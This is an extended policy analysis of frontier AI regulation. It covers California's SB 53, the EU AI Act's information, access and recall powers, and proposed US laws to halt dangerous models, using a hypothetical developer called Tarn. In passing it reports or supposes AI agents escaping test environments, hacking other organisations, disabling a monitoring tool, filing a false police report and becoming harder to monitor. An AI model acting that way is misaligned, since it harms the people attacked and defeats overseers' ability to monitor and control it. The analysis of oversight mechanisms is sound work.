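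Private groups have used the unfair competition law too. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations couldn't have sued under SB 53, but they filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The complaint cites escaped agents and alleges that one AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

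A lawsuit comes after the damage, and Bonta's will probably take years, so all this is weak evidence that ordinary law is enough, though opponents of new legislation could cite it. The suit does weaken the suspicion that California would be reluctant to act against its own industry. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

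There is less evidence from the first year that disclosure laws will inform later policy. Most of what the public learned about escaped agents came from victims, independent researchers and companies' own announcements. Reuters reported that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after researchers had discovered them. The confidential filings may contain more, but nobody outside the state government and the companies can currently judge how useful they are.

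### Complying with a weak framework

The main objection to laws like SB 53 is that a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Tarn could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it, or describe its safeguards so loosely that nobody could show it had failed to apply them. The threat of a fine may even encourage vagueness, since each precise commitment gives the Attorney General something to enforce. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying, dropping provisions on safety and liability.

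A company can also change a commitment before it blocks a release. If the model that Tarn finished training in June failed a test that the framework required for release, Tarn could remove the requirement in September and release the model in October. The law would require Tarn to publish and explain the change within 30 days, but wouldn't require the explanation to be a good one.

Supporters reply that publishing even a weak framework opens it to scrutiny. Researchers and customers can compare Tarn's framework with those of its competitors, and if the model later caused harm, Tarn's explanation for dropping the test would probably be one of the first documents a plaintiff's lawyer showed a jury. A company could drop private promises without anyone outside noticing. Publication therefore puts some pressure on companies to keep reasonable standards, as long as the frameworks are specific enough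 to compare and people read them.

A company with a weak framework must still meet its other legal duties. SB 53 states that its requirements add to those of other laws rather than replace them, so Tarn couldn't defend a reckless test by saying its framework allowed it. The legislature also didn't expect transparency to be enough, and its findings say that safety will also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and that further legislation may be needed for smaller companies.

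Supporters can also argue that if California had written minimum standards into the law in 2025, it would have had to choose them before the escapes of 2026 showed how badly a testing environment could fail. This is a good reason to start with disclosure but a weaker reason to stop there, particularly if models improve faster than legislators can learn from the filings. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but nobody has the job of recommending what a framework should contain.

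Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California needs better means of evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The need for information is already apparent in California Attorney General Bonta's case. He had to subpoena OpenAI for information about its incidents, and he alleges that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has cooperated constructively.

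## The case for a regulator that can demand information and access

California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI for information about incidents that had already happened. Supporters of a stronger regulator want officials to be able to ask for such information at any time, and to test a model themselves if the answers aren't good enough. They argue that published reports are of little use unless a public authority can check them.

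Suppose Tarn publishes a system card in October stating that its new model doesn't interfere with monitoring. The company's coding agent did interfere in August, but a reader of the system card couldn't know that. SB 53 prohibits such misleading statements, but the Office of Emergency Services can't demand the August logs that would expose this one. If a regulator could, Tarn's staff would write the system card knowing that an official might check it against the logs. The official wouldn't need to check every system card. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and the possibility of an audit still affects what people put in them.

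The European Union is the main working example. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, some of the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

### What the Act requires of developers

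The EU AI Act sets some duties for every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, and adds more for models with "systemic risk". These are, roughly, models capable enough to harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society in ways that could spread across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers must notify the European Commission of such models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the relevant dangers, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

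Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The duty to reduce risks partly answers this objection, because the Commission could find that Tarn had broken the law by doing too little about a risk, even if it had followed its framework exactly.

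A broad definition of harm gives officials a lot of discretion. US frontier laws and bills count only very large losses of life or money as catastrophic, whereas CSIS finds that the EU also considers disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. A developer can estimate whether an accident might cost a billion dollars, but it is harder to predict when officials will decide that a model's effect on fundamental rights is serious enough to require action.

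### What the Commission can do

| Provision | Power | Known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do it | None |
| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
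| Article 101 | Fine a developer | None |

The powers become more intrusive as a case goes on. If officials doubted Tarn's claim about monitoring, they would probably start by demanding its test records under Article 91. The request would have to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

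If the records don't show whether Tarn is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model to find out, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises it. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with Tarn about the company's internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

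Article 92 mentions access through a software interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, goes further. It lets officials ask for the model's weights and for any access that the company gives its own employees. They can also make Tarn switch off logging of their activity. Otherwise, Tarn could see which tests the officials ran and prepare the model for those tests next time.

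Under Article 93, the Commission could order Tarn to fix its monitoring or, in an extreme case, to take the model off the market. Tarn might avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter, an arrangement that Christoph compares with settlements in EU competition law. If Tarn had promised to repair the monitoring tool, the Commission could then enforce that promise with a fine.

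The July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a violation. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so officials would have to learn of the problem in time.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Tarn had a turnover of €10 billion, it could face a fine of up to €300 million, compared with a million dollars per violation under SB 53. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds documents or refuses access. If the fine for that were smaller, a company with something to hide might prefer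 to pay it.

Tarn would have some protection. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Tarn can give reasons for doubting that an outside expert is independent or qualified. If the Commission fines the company, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine, but it can also increase it.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks but doesn't specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

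A signatory writes a safety framework covering all its models, much like the one California requires, and a Model Report on each new model. The Model Report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and justifies the company's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes the findings of any outside evaluators who have tested the model.

Tarn would file its Model Report with the AI Office by the October release. The Code allows up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and provides an interim version. According to the European Commission, developers send both documents through an official platform that keeps them confidential. The AI Office should get the full text unless national security law requires redactions, but the public may see only a summary. Officials therefore learn more than they would from a document written for publication, while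 researchers and journalists have less chance to notice what the officials miss.

Tarn must also keep the Model Report up to date. It must revise the report if it has reason to believe that the original justification no longer holds, for example because a new tool lets the model do something its testers had ruled out. If Tarn plans a change that would undermine the justification, it must finish the revision before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, except for a model that hasn't changed in relevant ways or that Tarn is about to replace with a stronger one. For the October model, the first regular update would be due the following April.

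The Code also sets some minimum standards. SB 53 lets Tarn decide how well to protect its weights, but Kodama and Chen explain that a signatory to the Code must at least protect its models against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. "Insiders" includes a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

CSIS points out that the text of the AI Act doesn't require outside testing of very capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, nonetheless described it as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The specific commitment to outside testing is in the Code, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff's tests are enough.

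Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories, and under Article 101 it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must explain how their own measures meet them, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code point by point. They may also get more requests for information and model access.

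Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the copyright chapter, which it called overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second objection is fair on outside evaluators, where the Code demands more than the Act does. It is a weaker reason to reject the whole safety chapter, because Article 55 already requires much of that chapter in some form.

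### Four months of enforcement

The Commission was asking developers about their models before it could compel them to answer. OpenAI offered it access to its newest model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Financial Express reported that both companies briefed the Commission at the end of July, after disclosing that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

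The first formal requests followed within the month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The safety inquiry was probably smaller than that. According to Mondaq, the 30 or so companies had not published summaries of their training data, and the questions to them were about transparency and copyright.

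The Commission sent a separate set of requests about safety to some of the most advanced developers, which it did not name at first. According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. The last question would be hard to answer from published documents alone, because a system card might mention that an outside group tested the model but leave out the advice that the company ignored.

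In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

By November all the companies had answered the August requests, and Virkkunen wanted to know more. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

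In an interview reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen explained why a second round was needed. She said the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

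Her account supports the case for a regulator that can ask follow-up questions, because the incident reports did not give officials an overall view. It also shows a limit of Article 91, since a company can't hand over information it doesn't have. If Tarn had never noticed that its agent switched off the monitoring tool, officials might well have found nothing by demanding documents. They would have had to examine the logs or test the model themselves.

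The European Commission's power to demand access to models, which most distinguishes the European approach from California's, appears to be untested so far. The Commission had received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information by 24 November and had imposed no sanction, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". As of 4 December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had accepted OpenAI's offer of access or obtained access to the strongest models of any other American company.

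Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year. It first fined X under the law in December 2025, two years after opening the case, for €120 million. Christoph argues that opening cases early still made platforms take their duties more seriously. But frontier developers release several models in two years, so the Commission may fine a company long after the company has replaced the model at issue.

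The planned cases also depend on whether the Act covers the agents' escapes, which happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission can argue that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. Virkkunen has said that the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

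In Tarn's case, whether the exemption applies might depend on the date. Its agent disabled the monitoring tool in August, when the model was not yet on the market, so Tarn could try to rely on the exemption. If the same thing happened in November, after the release, Tarn would have much more trouble describing the model as a research project. If the courts accepted the exemption for unreleased models, the EU's powers would be weakest before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

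### Burden, delay and thin staffing

Companies object to the work involved and to not knowing what will satisfy officials. A developer that sells in Europe and the United States must prepare a Model Report for the EU as well as filings for California and New York, and the EU's rules cover more kinds of risk than either state's. Christoph, who is broadly sympathetic to the Act, warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but reveals little about safety.

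The Commission replies that its guidelines and the Code make the duties clearer, but uncertainty about them will probably last until it has decided some cases. The Code also saves developers some work by exempting similarly safe models from outside evaluation. When EU legislators postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, they left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. That was reasonable, because the postponed rules affect many ordinary businesses, while few companies can afford to train a model with systemic risk.

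Europeans may also get new models later than people elsewhere. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple postponed its AI features there because of a competition law. Both decisions came before the duties on general-purpose models applied, so they show that companies will delay European releases over regulation, but not that this Act has caused delays. The Code does not make companies wait for official approval, and outside evaluators can work while the company runs its own tests.

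Virkkunen thinks delay is sometimes justified. She said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also sees a clear danger that competition will push companies to release products they haven't tested enough.

Keeping a model out of Europe wouldn't necessarily keep Europeans safe from it. An agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a server in Paris whether or not its developer has European customers. Three civil society groups and several researchers say in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that AI systems attacked European computer systems this year. The Commission's power over developers under the Act depends mainly on their wanting to sell in the EU. If the rules drove a developer away, the Commission would lose most of its influence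 over that developer's models, while Europeans would still face some of the risk from them.

American politics adds to the difficulty. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. The first big cases would look one-sided however fairly officials chose them, because the July escapes that prompted the Commission's more detailed questions happened at two American companies. The Commission can point out that it also sent requests to companies in Europe and Asia, including Chinese ones.

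The most practical objection concerns staffing. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The changes that postponed the high-risk rules also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The open letter, which Pour Demain helped write, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

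The Commission has answered this objection mainly by hiring. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the AI Office. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and the Scientific Panel has begun to meet. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who could tell a small staff which records to request.

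Outside experts could do some of the testing, but they may not be independent. When the Commission appoints them, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them probably learned by working for the companies that make these models.

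## The case for government power to stop a model

The European Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but no US law designed for AI gives officials a similar power. Suppose Tarn reports to California, in its first summary of internal risk, that the new model can plan an attack on a power grid. The Office of Emergency Services would know about the danger but could not stop the October release. The Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that an older law, such as public nuisance law, covered a harm that had not happened yet.

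People who want the government to have the power to stop a model think that reports and access are of little use unless somebody can act on them. They also doubt that a developer under competitive pressure is the right judge of when to stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to an article republished by Ted Lieu's office.

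### What the bills would allow

Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Energy Department before release, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. The department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. It could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and a company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill makes release conditional only on taking part, and gives the department no clear power to keep a model off the market for doing badly in the tests.

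Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July 2026 to deal with emergencies. It would let the Homeland Security Department, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a company to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down completely. Without that ability, a shutdown order would achieve little. Tom's Hardware put the maximum penalty for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day.

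Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and two stronger proposals have followed. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

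The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three in which the government does the testing. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, also mentions "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

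The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much the company puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. These limits could apply to every large developer at once. An order against Tarn's model alone would do less to reduce the pressure to move quickly, because its competitors would be free to continue.

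Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, which are private assessors licensed by the government, would do the testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on these organizations for testing, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

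Anthropic has also drafted a bill and shared an early, private version with members of Congress, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Under that draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

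| Proposal | Who tests | When the government could stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | If the developer hasn't taken part in the testing programme | The bill itself bars the release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private assessors | If the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, with later review by a court |
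| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private assessors | If the model is dangerous, though without binding safety standards to measure it against | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Before release, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or at any time in an emergency | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private assessors | Before release, until the developer has approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
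| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | If there is a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

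### How the licensed assessors would work

An official who can halt a model needs someone to identify the danger. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* gives this job to independent verification organizations.

A firm that wants a licence would submit a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, explaining which tests it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would tell a developer to fix a problem. The Under Secretary could license the firm only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The firm could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

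The bill also requires an annual audit of whether Tarn has followed its own safety framework, but the licensed assessor would examine whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit and fail the assessment, so the bill addresses weak frameworks better than anything in SB 53 does.

However, the definition of "good enough" is unusual in that Tarn's safeguards meet it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

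The assessor would have access to Tarn's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, and sooner if it learned that an earlier conclusion no longer held. Tarn and the Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time, so Tarn couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The Under Secretary could also demand the supporting material or order an extra assessment, for example after an incident.

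Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that no fixed set of rules can keep up with AI. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July text protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so their accountability would depend almost entirely on the threat of losing their licence. Few firms would probably take the work without some protection. But developers choose their own assessors under the bill, and a firm that readily reported its clients might lose business. Much would therefore depend on how often the Under Secretary revoked licences.

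Industry groups object to the assessors for a different reason. NetChoice, a trade association, warned that the auditing provisions in the bill's June predecessor put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text lets developers impose narrow security rules on assessors and requires assessors to report any material limit on their access.

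The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs, and that government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, if the government can hire enough people.

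### An emergency order under the July text

Suppose the July version of the FRONTIER Act were in force, and Tarn had hired an assessor and released its model in October 2027. An order might proceed as follows.

1. On 1 November the assessor finds that a simple trick gets past the model's filters and that the model can then write software capable of shutting down a power grid. If it judges that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by 4 November.
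2. On 8 November the Secretary gives Tarn a provisional order to suspend the model. Tarn would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
3. Tarn has until 18 November to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days, show Tarn the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
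4. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 23 December, or a week after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
5. If the Secretary issues the final order on 20 December, it lasts for 90 days, until 19 March 2028. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time.
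6. Once there is a final order, Tarn can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and can cancel the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The suspension continues in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise.

Tarn could probably get the order lifted most quickly by repairing the filters. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer an application from Tarn. The order could also block only certain users or uses of the model, so that hospitals and schools kept their access while Tarn worked on the problem.

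The order would be hard to evade because it would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Tarn could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a manager who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Tarn has the least protection during the first 45 days. No court may review a provisional order before there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the order lapse in December, Tarn might never get a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful. At the pace of releases Dean Ball estimated, 45 days could be almost half the time before a competitor's next model. The Secretary couldn't repeat the provisional order on the same facts, which at least prevents a series of unreviewed suspensions.

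Anthropic's draft would reverse the sequence by having a judge decide before the model stops. That would better protect Tarn against a mistaken order, but the model would keep running while the judge decided. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, or hours if necessary, so the delay need not be long. The harder problem may be explaining a technical finding to a judge who has never seen one like it.

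The Secretary's power would begin as soon as the July text became law, but the assessors would come later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable firm got its licence. For the first 18 months or so, the government might have to rely mostly on incident reports and companies' own summaries to know when to intervene. The SAFE AI Act has a similar gap. Hashim and colleagues report that its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Ball estimates that four to six new models could come out in that time.

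Trahan's revision keeps the licensed assessors and the power to block models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say it also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

The biggest political change is that the bill would now leave stronger state laws in place, as would the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill's June predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

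### The suspension of June 2026

The Trump administration has already stopped frontier models without any of these bills. In June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. An article republished by Ted Lieu's office reports that the White House also clamped down on advanced OpenAI models over possible security risks.

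Export controls usually keep sensitive goods and technology out of other countries. US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a ban can cover a company's own foreign engineers. An online service rarely knows each customer's nationality, which may explain why a restriction on foreigners also ended access for Americans.

The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is poorly suited to this kind of decision. It lets the government act for national security and foreign policy reasons without finding that a catastrophe is near. Congress also exempted decisions under the statute from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face. If the administration relied on it in June, Anthropic had no right to the hearing, the expiry dates or the published finding that the FRONTIER Act would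 require.

Opponents of a halt power can cite the case as evidence that officials will use whatever authority they have against a company. Supporters can reply that refusing to pass a law didn't prevent the suspension and only left it without suitable rules. Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

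A new power to stop models would limit the government only if it replaced the existing ones. Under the July text, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court any restriction that bypassed the procedure. But the clause applies only when the risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. If the administration said it wanted to keep valuable technology from China, it could probably still use export controls. Anthropic's draft seems stricter. It would require the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls, to go to a judge to suspend a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one.

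### Mistakes, politics and delay

Officials will sometimes stop a safe model, because tests of AI agents are still immature and a dramatic laboratory result may depend on conditions that no customer would create. A mistaken halt could cost a company a large part of its revenue and interrupt services that others rely on. The FRONTIER Act limits the harm from a mistake through partial orders and expiry dates, but the company would get no compensation for a suspension that proved unnecessary.

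Officials may also fail to stop a dangerous model, particularly if they must show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Baker Botts points out that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused harm on that scale. To act after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commerce Secretary would have had to argue that the next escape could be far worse. The July text allows this argument because it requires only a risk of disaster, but a cautious Secretary might wait for stronger evidence.

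A less cautious Secretary might not need much justification. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly, since the word would otherwise add little. Until a court did, a Secretary who wanted to punish an uncooperative company would have wide latitude to find a reason.

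Political misuse is a realistic worry because the president can fire the Secretary at will. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can ignore the advice. But Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, and the public could read the final orders, apart from redactions. These safeguards would make abuse easier to detect but wouldn't prevent it. Anthropic's proposal has the strongest protection of any, because it requires a judge's approval.

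A halt power could discourage companies from being candid even more than fines do, since a worrying result might shut down the product. The July text gives assessors the duty to refer an emergency, which is important because the system then doesn't depend entirely on a company reporting evidence against itself, though it still depends on the company keeping proper records.

Concerns about delay apply mainly to the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, because an approval system affects every release, whereas an emergency power leaves most alone. With too few testers, even a short review could involve a long wait. The Institute for Security and Technology argues, about another proposal, that a compulsory government test is only as useful as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. The bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's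 *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such provision.

Government evaluators inside a company could reduce the delay by testing a model while engineers are still working on it. Supporters of approval before release can also point to models whose weights a developer publishes for anyone to download. Once thousands of people have copies, an order to the developer does little. For such models, checking before release may be the only government control that works.

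### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hashim and Irwin (2026) had already reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their own choosing after the election.

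Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. If they all supported a bill, it would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the usual way of blocking bills in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable. Trump has opposed binding rules on AI, and a presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House would have to join the Democrats.

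A narrow emergency power has a better chance of passing than licensing. Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Wiblin sees tentative signs that kill switches and compulsory incident reporting could attract enough Republicans to override a veto. Congress could also attach such measures to legislation that the president needs. The SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor, but its limits on the speed of AI development conflict directly with the administration's policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest to create openings, while divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

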